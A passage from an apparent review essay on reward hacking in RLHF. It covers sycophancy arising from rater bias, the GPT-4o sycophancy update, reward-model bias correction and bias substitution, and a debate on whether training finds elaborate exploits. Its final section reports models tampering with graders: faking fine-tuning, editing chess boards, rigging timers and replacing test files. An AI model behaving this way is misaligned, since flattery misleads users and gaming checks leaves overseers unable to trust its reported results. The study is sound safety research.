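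Best-of-N sampling differs slightly because it uses only the ranking of the answers. In the same example, it chooses a sycophantic answer whenever at least one of the N answers is sycophantic. If 30% of answers are sycophantic, sampling four is enough to raise the chance of choosing one to 76%. The result would be the same if agreement earned 0.001 instead of 1, as long as nothing else affected the score.

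The average reward does not always predict what happens under strong optimization. Suppose agreeing answers still earn 1, but one correction in ten is excellent and earns 3, while the rest earn 0. Corrections average only 0.3, so weak optimization (β = 2) raises agreement from 30% to 34%. Stronger optimization (β = 0.5) favours the excellent corrections, and agreement falls to 7%. Strong optimization can instead increase agreement if a few sycophantic answers score extremely well. Because stronger optimization makes the result depend more on the most highly rewarded answers, it does not always reduce truthfulness.

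### From rater bias to an agreement penalty

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two answers' rewards is the log-odds that raters choose the first answer over the second. With unlimited data and a reward model that can fit them exactly, the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer when comparing one of each. A gap of 1, as in the example, means that raters choose the agreeing answer 73% of the time.

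A much smaller bias can have the same effect when β is lower. If raters choose agreement 55% of the time, the reward gap is only 0.2. At β = 0.1, that gap still raises a 30% agreement rate to 76%, the same increase that a 73% preference produces at β = 0.5. The weak preferences in Anthropic's data could therefore in theory produce a very sycophantic model, but actual training probably moves a policy less than the formula implies, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues found, and the rewards for accuracy and other qualities also matter.

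The average log-odds can have a different sign from the majority preference. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, while the other 10% win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of all comparisons, but their average reward is lower than that of corrections, because a 1% win rate corresponds to very negative log-odds. Shapira and colleagues also show that the link between rater bias and reward can fail if the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters badly, unless the bias is large compared with the error.

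They conjecture that raters may reward agreement partly because the raters share the user's misconception. If so, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Chatbot Arena's results on invalid moral claims fit this prediction, but the overall gap was slightly larger in Anthropic's comparisons.

Their proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops optimization from increasing agreement is:

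λ = β · log(m₁/m₀), or 0 if this is negative

In the example, m₁/m₀ is e^(1/β), so λ is 1. The penalty cancels the reward for agreeing, and the agreement rate stays at 30%. Among policies that do not increase agreement, the resulting policy is the closest to the ordinary RLHF policy in KL divergence. The penalty would leave any sycophancy from earlier training in place. Developers would need a detector that recognizes agreement with false beliefs, and a policy might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, for example by agreeing with the user in vague terms.

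Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using prompts from the tests by Sharma and colleagues. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to correct the user, then scored them with three open reward models. The supportive answers had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of prompts.

The researchers then drew new answers from a different model and used best-of-N to choose among them. As N increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. They also found that one model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before.

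The 30% to 40% figure is approximate. The instructions to support the user probably also produced a warmer tone, and the study did not control for length or sentiment. Some of the prompts contain no false belief, such as one in which the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue. The best-of-N result is more convincing because those answers came from a model without the special instructions, though how a reward model scores style could still have influenced the result.

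Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a test with reinforcement learning, using a language model as the grader instead of human raters. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude write grading instructions for each. Their request did not mention sycophancy, but the instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong."

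For each value, the researchers trained one small Llama model with instructions favouring the value and another with instructions favouring its opposite. After 10 steps, the models trained to show the value agreed inappropriately 0.3 percentage points more often than their opposites. The gap grew to 1.7 points after 500 steps and 3.0 after 1,000, when the rates were 39.9% and 36.9%. All 20 pairs differed in the expected direction. Further optimization amplified the bias, but the effect was small even though the researchers had chosen the values to produce it. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions.

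### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed product is the update OpenAI released in late April 2025 to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the model had become fawning. OpenAI published a first account of the problem, then a much more detailed one on May 2.

The news summary *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI attributed the change to overtraining on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. This new reward signal weakened the influence of other reward models that had limited sycophancy.

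A simple calculation shows how reweighting could do this. Suppose the existing rewards score correction 0.5 higher than agreement, while thumbs-up reactions score agreement 1 higher. If the reactions have a weight of 20% and the existing rewards 80%, the total still favours correction by 0.2. If the reactions have a weight of 40%, the total favours agreement by 0.1, and optimization begins to push toward agreement. OpenAI's actual weights are not public. But the reactions come from the people whose beliefs and work the assistant is discussing, and Shapira and colleagues expect the bias to be strongest in that situation.

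OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. Testers' instructions focused on tone and style and did not explicitly mention sycophancy. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but the company released it after positive results from A/B tests, in which some users got the new version and others the old one. If those tests measured the same kind of short-term approval that the reward did, a model that exploited the reward would have looked like an improvement.

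A few days after the release, OpenAI restored an earlier version. According to Longterm Wiki, it also planned to revise its training objectives and evaluation criteria and do more adversarial testing for approval-seeking. The case is good evidence that sycophancy can increase sharply in a real product. The evidence about the cause is weaker because it rests on OpenAI's own account and outsiders cannot examine the rewards.

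### Sycophancy in more recent models

Sycophancy rates vary widely among models released since then. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written to provoke inappropriate agreement and found rates from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some of the Claude models close to zero. The test included Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which now have successors. The messages came from invented users and used tactics such as flattery and emotional pressure, so these rates do not estimate how often the models are sycophantic in ordinary use.

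All 14 models probably had some preference training. If so, such training does not necessarily leave a model very sycophantic. The study cannot show which training choices made some models less sycophantic than others.

On average, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, but with only 14% from users who seemed open to it. This is roughly what we would expect if training had rewarded the models for pleasing the user, although they could also have learned this behavior from ordinary human conversation.

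Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the message, not just to the extra text.

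## What happens when one exploit is removed

If training settles on the easiest exploit, removing that exploit should shift training to the next easiest. Two papers from 2026 test parts of this prediction. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein and colleagues tried to remove biases from reward models. Lamparth and colleagues penalized one bias during training and measured what else changed in the policy. They call it *bias substitution* when removing one exploit from the reward shifts optimization to a correlated one. Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers, so the two are not fully independent.

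### Subtracting a bias from the score

Fein and colleagues tested five open reward models. Three from the Skywork family and one from AllenAI are recent and score near the top of a public leaderboard. The fifth, DeBERTa, is older and much weaker.

To find the direction for hedging, they used pairs of answers that differed only in whether they began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". As in the study by Vennemeyer and colleagues, the direction p is the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of answer, here taken from the reward model's last layer and scaled to length 1. They then removed the part of each answer's activations h that lay along p:

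corrected h = h − α · (p · h) · p

The product p · h measures how strongly the answer shows the feature, and α sets the strength of the correction, usually 1. If the score is a weighted sum of the activations, w · h, then the corrected score is:

w · h − α · (w · p) · (p · h)

The factor w · p measures how strongly the feature affects the reward, and setting α = 1 reduces that effect to zero. The correction needs no retraining, but it adjusts for the feature at the same rate in every answer.

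On four sets of questions with known answers, hedging the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. After the correction, no model's accuracy dropped by more than 1.8 points.

The correction also revealed a more sensible preference. On the exam-style test MMLU, Skywork's Llama-based model had preferred the plain version of a correct answer to the hedged version about 99% of the time, whether or not it could identify the correct answer. After the correction, it preferred the plain version 65% of the time when it could identify the correct answer and 34% of the time when it couldn't. The reward model evidently had some information about its own reliability, which its general bias against hedging had hidden.

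To test for length bias, the researchers had a small Llama model write correct and incorrect solutions to school maths problems, then pad the correct ones from an average of 171 words to 477. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above an incorrect one.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Padded correct solution | Padded, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
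| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa scored longer solutions higher whether or not they were correct. The newer models favor shorter solutions. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected. The AllenAI model scored a wrong solution above a padded correct one 44% of the time, so a policy trained on it could sometimes raise its reward by giving a short, wrong solution. The small Llama model that did the padding may have introduced mistakes, but they can't explain most of the AllenAI model's 25-point drop, because removing the length direction recovered 19 of those points.

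On RewardBench2, a benchmark with varied prompts, the newer models' rewards still rose with length, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, so the models do not penalize all long answers.

Reward models also favoured options based on their position in a list, and linear correction was less reliable for this bias. On multiple-choice maths, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across positions fell from 27.7 points to 4.3, but for the smallest Skywork model it only fell from 17.2 to 16.0.

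A correction that is too strong can destroy useful information. In another test, the researchers added a low, medium or high confidence rating to correct answers and checked whether each reward model preferred higher ratings on questions it could answer. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at α = 1, then fell to about zero at α = 1.5. For Skywork-Llama-8B, α = 1 already lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13. Combining the corrections, however, lowered accuracy on RewardBench2 by only about one point on average.

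### Why agreement resists the correction

To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions that a reward model got right on its own, then added a message in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The reward models switched to the user's answer between 24% (Skywork-Qwen-8B) and 63% (DeBERTa) of the time.

Removing a direction for agreement, found by comparing answers that matched the user's suggestion with answers that did not, usually reduced agreement with both false and true suggestions. On one set of questions, Skywork-Qwen-8B's rate of agreement with false suggestions fell from 36.5% to 16.0%. When the model had been wrong and the user was right, its rate of switching to the right answer fell from 57.0% to 16.8%. On multiple-choice maths, the AllenAI model got worse in both ways. Its rate of agreement with false suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%, and its rate of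 agreement with true ones fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

The researchers also trained linear classifiers on the reward models' activations to tell agreement with true suggestions from agreement with false ones. These classifiers scored between 0.49 and 0.77, where guessing would score 0.5. Similar classifiers scored 0.84 to 1.00 at telling long answers from short ones.

Fein and colleagues call sycophancy a "high-complexity" bias for this reason. The correction is complex, even if the exploit is simple. Suppose a reward model adds 1 to the score of any answer that agrees with the user. Subtracting 1 from those answers is also very simple, but it penalizes agreement with true claims just as much as agreement with false ones. To remove only the bad agreement, a developer needs to know which claims are true, and agreement would have been less useful to a reward model that could reliably tell. So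 agreement may well be a simple feature even though agreement with false claims is not.

Pessimists about simplicity bias would predict roughly this result, since rewarding agreement is the simpler rule and fits most of the training data if users are usually right. But the result doesn't show that the reward models learned this rule for that reason, since raters who liked agreement would have produced the same feature.

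Larger models might separate the two kinds of agreement better. Vennemeyer and colleagues found nearly perpendicular directions for them in the later layers of a 30-billion-parameter model. The largest reward models here have 8 billion parameters. Corrections that are not limited to a single direction may also help. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports such a method. When the wrong answer flattered the user, its reward models were usually more accurate than those from two alternative methods. The test did not measure how a trained policy behaves.

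Linear correction has had some success with flattery. Lamparth and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman subtracted a linear estimate of sycophancy from the reward, then used best-of-N to select comments on poems. With one reward model, flattery increased with N before the change and decreased after it. Subtraction may have worked better here because praise for a poem is less closely tied to facts than agreement about a sum. But the experiment did not measure whether the comments were still useful.

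The other bias that Fein and colleagues call resistant is a preference for the writing style of particular language models. For each of ten language models, they measured how probable an answer was under that model compared with the other nine, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in magnitude, though one reached 0.37. The evidence that this bias resists correction is weaker than the evidence for sycophancy, because it comes from classifiers instead of corrected rewards, and because removing one direction lowered the classifiers' scores to between 0.53 and 0.62, similar to the result for length.

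### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

Lamparth and colleagues tested what happens to a policy when developers penalize length. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. The reward came from Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the five reward models above, minus a charge for length:

reward = reward model's score − λ · (number of tokens) / 100

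At λ = 8, an extra hundred tokens lowers the score by 8 points. The researchers trained with four random seeds at each of three values of λ, making twelve runs of 600 steps.

| | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
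| Accuracy on MMLU | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Correct answers dropped after a user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

TriviaQA consists of factual questions that the model answers in its own words, while MMLU is multiple-choice. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change, so the penalty, rather than RLHF in general, must have caused the changes. Stated confidence also became less informative, as the chance that a correct answer carried higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.72 without the penalty to 0.65 at λ = 8. The penalty would have looked successful if only length and MMLU had been checked.

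Lamparth and colleagues conclude that optimization pressure moved from length to confidence. However, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points between λ = 0 and λ = 8, and 15 of those points came from falling accuracy and only four from rising confidence. The size of the fall in accuracy is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval for accuracy at λ = 8 of 29% to 52%.

There was also little length exploitation to remove. Without a penalty, answers grew by only 12 tokens, perhaps because the training setup capped them at 256. The strongest penalty made answers shorter than the starting model's. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effects of rewarding short answers than about the effects of removing an exploit the policy was using.

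The researchers favour the explanation that shorter answers leave out hedges, which reward models score lower. This is plausible, but "84%" is no shorter than "81%", so the length penalty could not have favoured the higher number directly. The policy would have had to generalize from dropping hedges to stating higher confidence. The researchers did not test whether the reward model rewarded stated confidence in this run, or whether the policy refused more questions, which would also lower its accuracy.

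Sycophancy did not change significantly. The starting model already abandoned 65% of its correct answers when a user objected, which may have left little room for an increase. All twelve runs used the same small policy, reward model and set of prompts, so other combinations could give different results.

### Why a fixed test set can miss the problem

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of previously collected answers. A correction can pass this test and still fail when developers use the reward model to choose new answers or train on them.

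*Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, which subtracts the average reward at each length, is an example. Lamparth and colleagues applied it to the same five reward models and used each to choose the best of 64 answers to a prompt. Across all prompts together, the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N only compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average absolute correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. For the smallest Skywork model, the correlation went from +0.09 to −0.23, so a mild preference for longer answers became a stronger preference for shorter ones. With the AllenAI model, the accuracy of the chosen answers to maths problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

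The researchers also use a simple mathematical model to show how the result depends on the base policy. Suppose each answer has a length, a level of confidence and a true quality, all measured in standard deviations and following bell curves among the base policy's answers. The learned reward pays a for each unit of length, b for confidence and 1 for quality. In this model the covariance rule for weak optimization is exact at any β, so removing the payment for length has these effects:

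change in confidence = −ρ · a/β

change in quality = −σ · a/β

Here ρ is the correlation between length and confidence among the base policy's answers, and σ is the correlation between length and quality. If a/β is 1, four base policies could give four different outcomes from the same correction:

| ρ | σ | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | Successful removal |
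| −0.3 | −0.2 | +0.3 | +0.2 | Improvement that hides a new bias |
| −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.3 | −0.2 | Harmful bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | Overcorrection |

A correction can also leave quality unchanged, whether or not another feature shifts. The same method can have different outcomes depending on the data developers use to estimate the correction, such as human judgments or a language model's.

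A fixed test set contains the same answers whichever base policy the developers train, so every score computed from those answers is the same in all four rows. Lamparth and colleagues prove that developers cannot distinguish the outcomes using any such score, even one that includes the true quality of every test answer. Adding test questions or measuring more kinds of bias would not help.

Test sets are still useful, because the proof only shows that they fail for some base policies. In one study the paper cites, researchers trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of error. Accuracy on a standard benchmark predicted how well the resulting policies did, with a rank correlation of 0.75 under best-of-N and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. Accuracy is therefore a useful signal, but a policy can still do much better or worse than it predicts.

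Developers can distinguish the outcomes by comparing the answers a policy gives after optimization with and without the correction. They need to measure the change in true quality and in each of the other exploits. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with a second, unrelated base policy. They prove that these measurements are sufficient, but this is nearly true by definition because they define the outcomes by the same quantities. Developers still need a trustworthy measure of quality, and the test can't detect a shift to an exploit they did not think to measure.

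Fein and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on fixing biases in preference learning. None reported enough to show that a bias had been removed without another replacing it. Five had evidence of lower quality in at least one setting, including Fein and colleagues' own correction, which made the AllenAI model choose worse answers to general prompts. Twelve reported better answers from the policy but did not measure enough of the other exploits. The remaining thirteen either did not isolate the fix's effect on the quality of the policy's answers or did not measure it. Most of these fixes may work well, but nobody has checked whether they also change something else. None of the 30 works measured confidence in the policy's answers.

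### The next simplest exploit or the most correlated one

In the mathematical model, whether removing the reward for length raises or lowers confidence depends only on how length and confidence are correlated. The formula for the change in confidence does not include b, the reward for confidence. If long answers tend to be less confident, the reward for length holds confidence down, so removing it makes answers more confident even when the reward model does not reward confidence. This increase does not require optimization pressure to shift from one exploit to another.

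Optimization pressure can shift to other features, as the prediction suggests, if developers hold the total KL divergence fixed instead of β. The policy can then use the divergence it no longer uses on length to increase other features. If the features are uncorrelated, it increases each of them, including true quality, in proportion to its weight in the reward. A feature's simplicity makes no difference here either, because every feature in the model is a single number.

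The evidence from real training also fits correlation better than a fixed order of simplicity. Lamparth and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Miao and colleagues that used the same kind of length penalty with a different reward model and different policies. The remaining problem in that experiment was excessive refusals. If simplicity alone determined the next exploit, the same fix should usually lead to the same next exploit. But Miao and colleagues showed the refusals only through examples and did not compare them with a policy trained without the penalty, so the penalty may not have caused them.

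The link between length and sycophancy can change direction. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a personal conflict. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, so a length penalty might encourage endorsement. They also report that in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), a policy trained to exploit either length or sycophancy came to exploit the other more. The length exploit in that case was verbosity, so a length penalty might reduce sycophancy.

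An audit of the reward model from the GRPO experiment found an even simpler exploit than confidence. The reward model gave higher scores to text with three spaces between words, a change a short program could make. Lamparth and colleagues did not report whether their policy learned to add the spaces. A base policy almost never produces text like this, so weak optimization would hardly make it more common, even though the exploit is simple.

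These results do not rule out a role for simplicity bias, because the reward model in the GRPO experiment was frozen. Simplicity bias has more influence when a reward model learns from comparisons, so a fairer test would remove one shortcut from those comparisons and see which feature a new reward model learns. Lamparth and colleagues note that suppressing one shortcut in image classification has made networks rely more on another. The closest result for reward models is mixed. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT comparisons for length, the new reward model was barely better than chance, so it had not found another easy cue that predicted human choices well. No study has yet removed one exploit and left a reward model two others, one simpler and one more strongly correlated with the removed exploit, to see which it learns.

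### Fixes tested on a policy's own answers

Some length fixes do work on the answers a policy produces. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO doubled the average answer length of Qwen3-8B, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A version that rescales the rewards kept it at 1,178, while the model's score on Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark, rose from 77.2 to 92.8. Its gains across the tests were similar to or better than those from ordinary GRPO. Answers grew longer early in training, then shrank once quality levelled off. The policy was exploiting length here, so this is a better test of removing an exploit than the experiment with the 3-billion-parameter model. But the reported results cover length and chat quality, not confidence or sycophancy.

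Human judges also preferred a policy trained with a correction for length bias. Shen and colleagues trained a small extra model alongside the main reward model to absorb the effect of length, then discarded the extra model before training the policy. According to Lamparth and colleagues, people preferred the resulting policy to an ordinary one 57% of the time, counting each tie as half a win, and its answers were shorter.

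Fein and colleagues tested their linear correction less rigorously, using it only to choose among 64 answers from a small model. After an adjustment for length, a language model judge preferred the answers chosen with the correction 51.5% to 54.4% of the time for four of the five reward models, but only 46.2% of the time for the AllenAI model. On maths problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa, the one model that had strongly favoured long answers.

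## Are elaborate exploits too complex for training to find?

Padding an answer, sounding confident and agreeing with the user are fairly mild exploits. A policy could in principle also raise its reward by threatening or bribing its raters, or by deceiving them in elaborate ways. Some optimists doubt that training would find exploits like these, because they seem too complex.

### The argument in steps

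Simplicity-based optimism has three premises:

1. Training favours simple solutions.
2. Elaborate exploits, such as manipulating raters, are complex.
3. The intended behaviour is simple.

If all three premises are true, training tends towards the intended behaviour, and any failures are mild. Even if the intended behaviour is complex, premises 1 and 2 could still keep failures mild, as long as only elaborate exploits are dangerous.

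Nobody seems to have made this argument in exactly this form, but optimists have defended parts of it. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, wrote *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023) in reply to a podcast in which Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist, argued that AI was almost certain to end humanity. Pope states that gradient descent has very strong simplicity biases, and the experiments on small networks support him. But he makes the point in passing, while comparing gradient descent with evolution, and doesn't conclude from it that AI will be safe. His optimism depends more on data. He thinks developers can instil a behaviour roughly to the extent that they have examples of it, and human text contains many examples of people acting on human values.

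A claim close to premise 3 appears in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), Zack Davis's dialogue between an optimist, Simplicia, and a pessimist, Doomimir. Simplicia describes networks that learned modular arithmetic (adding numbers as on a clock face) from some of the possible sums and then got the rest right. Far more functions fit only the training sums than fit all of them, so she infers that networks somehow favour the correct solution. She hopes good behaviour will generalise the same way, as text and images seem to.

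A reader's comment on *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* comes closest to premise 2. The commenter expects gradient descent to produce the simplest arrangement that gives the trained behaviour. In the commenter's view, even a model trained to have some effect on the future would learn shortcuts long before it learned to model the world and steer it towards a goal. The comment is about long-range planning, and the reconstruction extends it to the manipulation of raters.

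### The case for mild failures

Davis and the researcher John Wentworth continued the dialogue in the comments, with Davis as Simplicia and Wentworth as Doomimir. Wentworth warned that he was playing a character and wouldn't necessarily say everything Doomimir said.

Simplicia expects some sycophancy, but she finds it much less frightening than a model that spontaneously threatens or bribes its raters, which would have a large KL divergence from the base policy. Her claim differs slightly from premise 2, because she is saying that threats are rare in the base policy, not that they are complex.

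Simplicia also thinks that language models are safer than systems trained by reinforcement learning alone. In a 2017 experiment, a robot hand trained from scratch on human judgments learned to move between the ball and the camera so that it appeared to be grasping the ball. Language models, by contrast, get most of their abilities from pretraining, and RLHF only adjusts them. The reinforcement learning in RLHF strengthens whatever earned reward before, which is not the same as planning to get as much reward as possible. She compares this to a person who avoids heroin because they don't want to become an addict, even though taking it would make them want more.

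Pope adds that training a model to have good values is unlike computer security, because no intelligent adversary is looking for flaws. In security, a defence that blocks 99% of new attacks soon blocks almost none, since attackers adapt to it. But if an alignment technique works 99% of the time, gradient descent's biases won't change in a way that defeats it. He accepts that users attack finished models, and that a badly misaligned AI would itself be an adversary.

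However, optimization can find flaws without intelligence. Nobody was trying to fool the reward model of Stiennon and colleagues, and the policy still learned to write "pls halp". Pope's remedy for models that learn the wrong thing is to avoid rewarding bad actions, but he concedes this is hard because developers often don't know exactly what a learned reward function rewards.

Blind search does have limits. Suppose an exploit takes five unusual steps, and the policy takes each one in a tenth of its attempts. If only the complete sequence earns extra reward, the policy completes it about once in 100,000 attempts. If every step earns a little, the next step is rewarded about once in ten attempts, and the policy can learn the steps one by one. Persuasion probably earns reward gradually in this way, since a slightly more convincing argument should score slightly higher, but threats probably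 don't, because a half-hearted threat is likely to score worse than none. So premise 2 is most plausible for exploits that earn extra reward only when complete.

### Threats and tricks

Simplicia asks why a model that can think of threatening its raters doesn't do it. Wentworth replies that threats don't work very well. A rater knows the model can neither hurt nor pay them. He recalls a Boy Scout exercise in which each person had to talk a partner into opening a fist. As he remembers it, only two people succeeded. One paid his partner a dollar, and Wentworth tricked his partner into thinking the exercise was over. The people who tried threats and empty promises failed.

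Tricks like Wentworth's take advantage of predictable mistakes by raters, and such tricks can be very simple. If raters like detailed citations and have no time to check them, a policy can earn reward by inventing citations. If raters share a popular false belief, the policy can earn reward by repeating it. On a medical question, that could do far more harm than a clumsy bribe. The argument that failures will be mild depends on harmful exploits being complex, and these examples suggest that many are simple.

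Wentworth also argues that pretraining makes raters easier to exploit, because a model trained on internet text has learned a great deal about what people get wrong. Davis had brought up the researcher Paul Christiano's 2015 distinction between two systems for labelling videos. One predicts which label a human would give, while the other connects descriptions to videos directly, roughly as a person's brain does. A video showing the words "I'll give you $100 if you classify this as an apple" might fool only the system that predicts humans. According to Davis's summary, a search for short programs would tend to find the system that predicts humans, and a search for small circuits would tend to find the direct one, so which is simpler depends on whether simplicity means program length or circuit size.

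Wentworth thinks the bribe is easy to learn about anyway, since people understand it at once. Simplicia replies that a model can explain bribery because such explanations appear online, which doesn't mean it will use bribery to get reward. She is right that knowing about an exploit is different from using it. But if the model already knows about bribery, training has much less left to find, so the exploit's complexity offers little protection.

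The evidence Wentworth and Davis exchange doesn't settle the question. Wentworth has heard from people who work with RLHF that larger models exploit rater mistakes more. Davis asks for details and suspects that those people saw garbled outputs like "pls halp". He also cites Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size made little difference to overoptimization, but that experiment contained no human mistakes for a larger policy to exploit. Wen and colleagues' study of persuasive wrong answers is more relevant, though all its policies were small and its setup is disputed.

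### How much a KL penalty protects

Simplicia's argument relies on a threatening model being far from the base policy. Wentworth objects that nobody has derived any safety guarantee from a small KL divergence, and a short calculation shows that it gives only weak protection.

Suppose a fraction p of the base policy's answers contain a threat. The closest policy that always threatens has a KL divergence of log(1/p), which is 6.9 if p is one in a thousand and 13.8 if p is one in a million. For comparison, choosing the best of 256 answers gives at most about 4.5. These are fairly large distances, as Simplicia says, but the objective allows them if the reward is high enough. If all other answers score the same, the optimal policy threatens in half its answers when threats score higher by about:

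extra reward = β · log(1/p)

At β = 0.1, this advantage is 0.69 for a one-in-a-thousand behaviour and 1.38 for a one-in-a-million behaviour. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an advantage of 1.38 means that raters choose the threatening answer 80% of the time. Real raters would surely not do this. Their dislike of threats, as Wentworth argues, protects them much more than the rarity of threats does.

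A harmful change can also be close to the base policy. If the base policy gives a popular but false answer 40% of the time, a policy that always gives it has a KL divergence of only log(1/0.4), or 0.92 nats. KL divergence measures how unusual the new behaviour is, and unusual answers aren't necessarily worse.

Best-of-N can choose a threat only if at least one of the N answers contains one, so it can't make threats more than N times as common. With N = 256, a one-in-a-million behaviour stays below one in 3,900. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. A policy with the same KL divergence as best-of-256, 4.5, could show that behaviour in as many as 37% of its answers.

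Reinforcement learning can reward a behaviour only after the model has tried it. If a behaviour appears in one in a million answers, a training run that samples 100,000 answers has only about a 10% chance of including it even once. This supports the view that training is unlikely to find elaborate exploits, but only if those exploits stay rare throughout training. A more capable model, or one that reasons about how to get a high score, may try them much more often.

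### The exploits that developers miss

Wentworth's more serious objection is that threats and bribes are easy to recognize, so developers would notice and fix them. He worries about exploits that nobody recognizes as failures. A model might recommend options that work well at first but cause terrible harm decades later, as leaded petrol did. Raters score an answer right after reading it, so their scores can't reflect that harm.

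Simplicia is reassured that developers can study current models and correct them, and that this process hasn't failed yet. Wentworth asks how anyone would know if it had, since developers who miss an exploit carry on as if everything were fine.

Suppose a model has learned 20 crude exploits and 20 subtle ones, and its developers notice 95% of the crude ones but only 10% of the subtle ones. They find 19 crude exploits and two subtle ones, so about 90% of the known exploits are crude. After they fix these, one crude exploit and 18 subtle ones remain. This invented example doesn't show that subtle exploits exist, but it does show why a list of known exploits is poor evidence that exploits in general are crude. A subtle exploit also needn't be complex, since repeating a common misconception is very simple but hard to notice.

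To find exploits that raters miss, researchers have to judge answers by a better standard than the one used in training. Researchers who rely on ordinary human ratings, as Stiennon and colleagues did for their rising and falling curve, can't detect mistakes in those ratings. Hosking and colleagues found such mistakes by carefully checking their crowdworkers' work.

OpenAI's research on weak-to-strong generalization also meets this condition. A weak model labels the training data for a stronger one, and the researchers know the right answers. One commenter on the dialogue points out that stronger models kept doing better even though the weak model stayed the same, so imperfect labels aren't a disaster. Another replies that the strong model copied many of the weak model's errors when they were easy to predict. A preference for long or agreeable answers is presumably one of the easier errors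 to predict.

### Tampering with tests

Since that exchange, developers have greatly expanded the use of reinforcement learning, much of it on programming and other tasks that a computer can grade. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* (2025) collects examples of what the resulting models did.

| Model or system | Task | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | Speed up a script that fine-tunes a model | Copied an existing model and added random noise so that it looked fine-tuned |
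| o1-preview, DeepSeek-R1 | Beat a strong chess program | Sometimes replaced the opponent with a dummy or edited the board into a winning position |
| o3 | Speed up a calculation on a graphics chip | Copied the reference program's output, then tampered with the timer |
| OpenAI model in training | Repair code until all tests pass | Replaced a software library and 19 other files with stand-ins |
| Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer | Speed up programs for graphics chips | Reused memory in which the reference program had left the answer |

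The post argues that older systems usually found exploits by accident, whereas these models often reason about how the grader works and cheat on purpose. In a code comment, o3 called its own approach a "cheating route". The post suggests that reinforcement learning taught the models to persist and try unusual solutions, and may have rewarded cheating directly wherever the grading was flawed. The models are also more capable, and many of these exploits would have been too difficult for any model before 2024.

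METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found attempts to cheat in only 1% to 2% of o3's runs on two sets of tasks. But developers can miss an exploit, as Sakana did when it released its system and the system's supposedly faster programs without noticing the problem. Outside researchers discovered it.

Whether these exploits are complex again depends on what "complex" means. They take several steps and considerable skill, but most of the ideas behind them can be stated in a few words, such as "copy the answer" or "change the clock". Replacing 20 files, for example, only repeats one idea 20 times. Cheating was often easier than doing the task, and o1-preview faked the fine-tuning only after several failed attempts to speed up the script.

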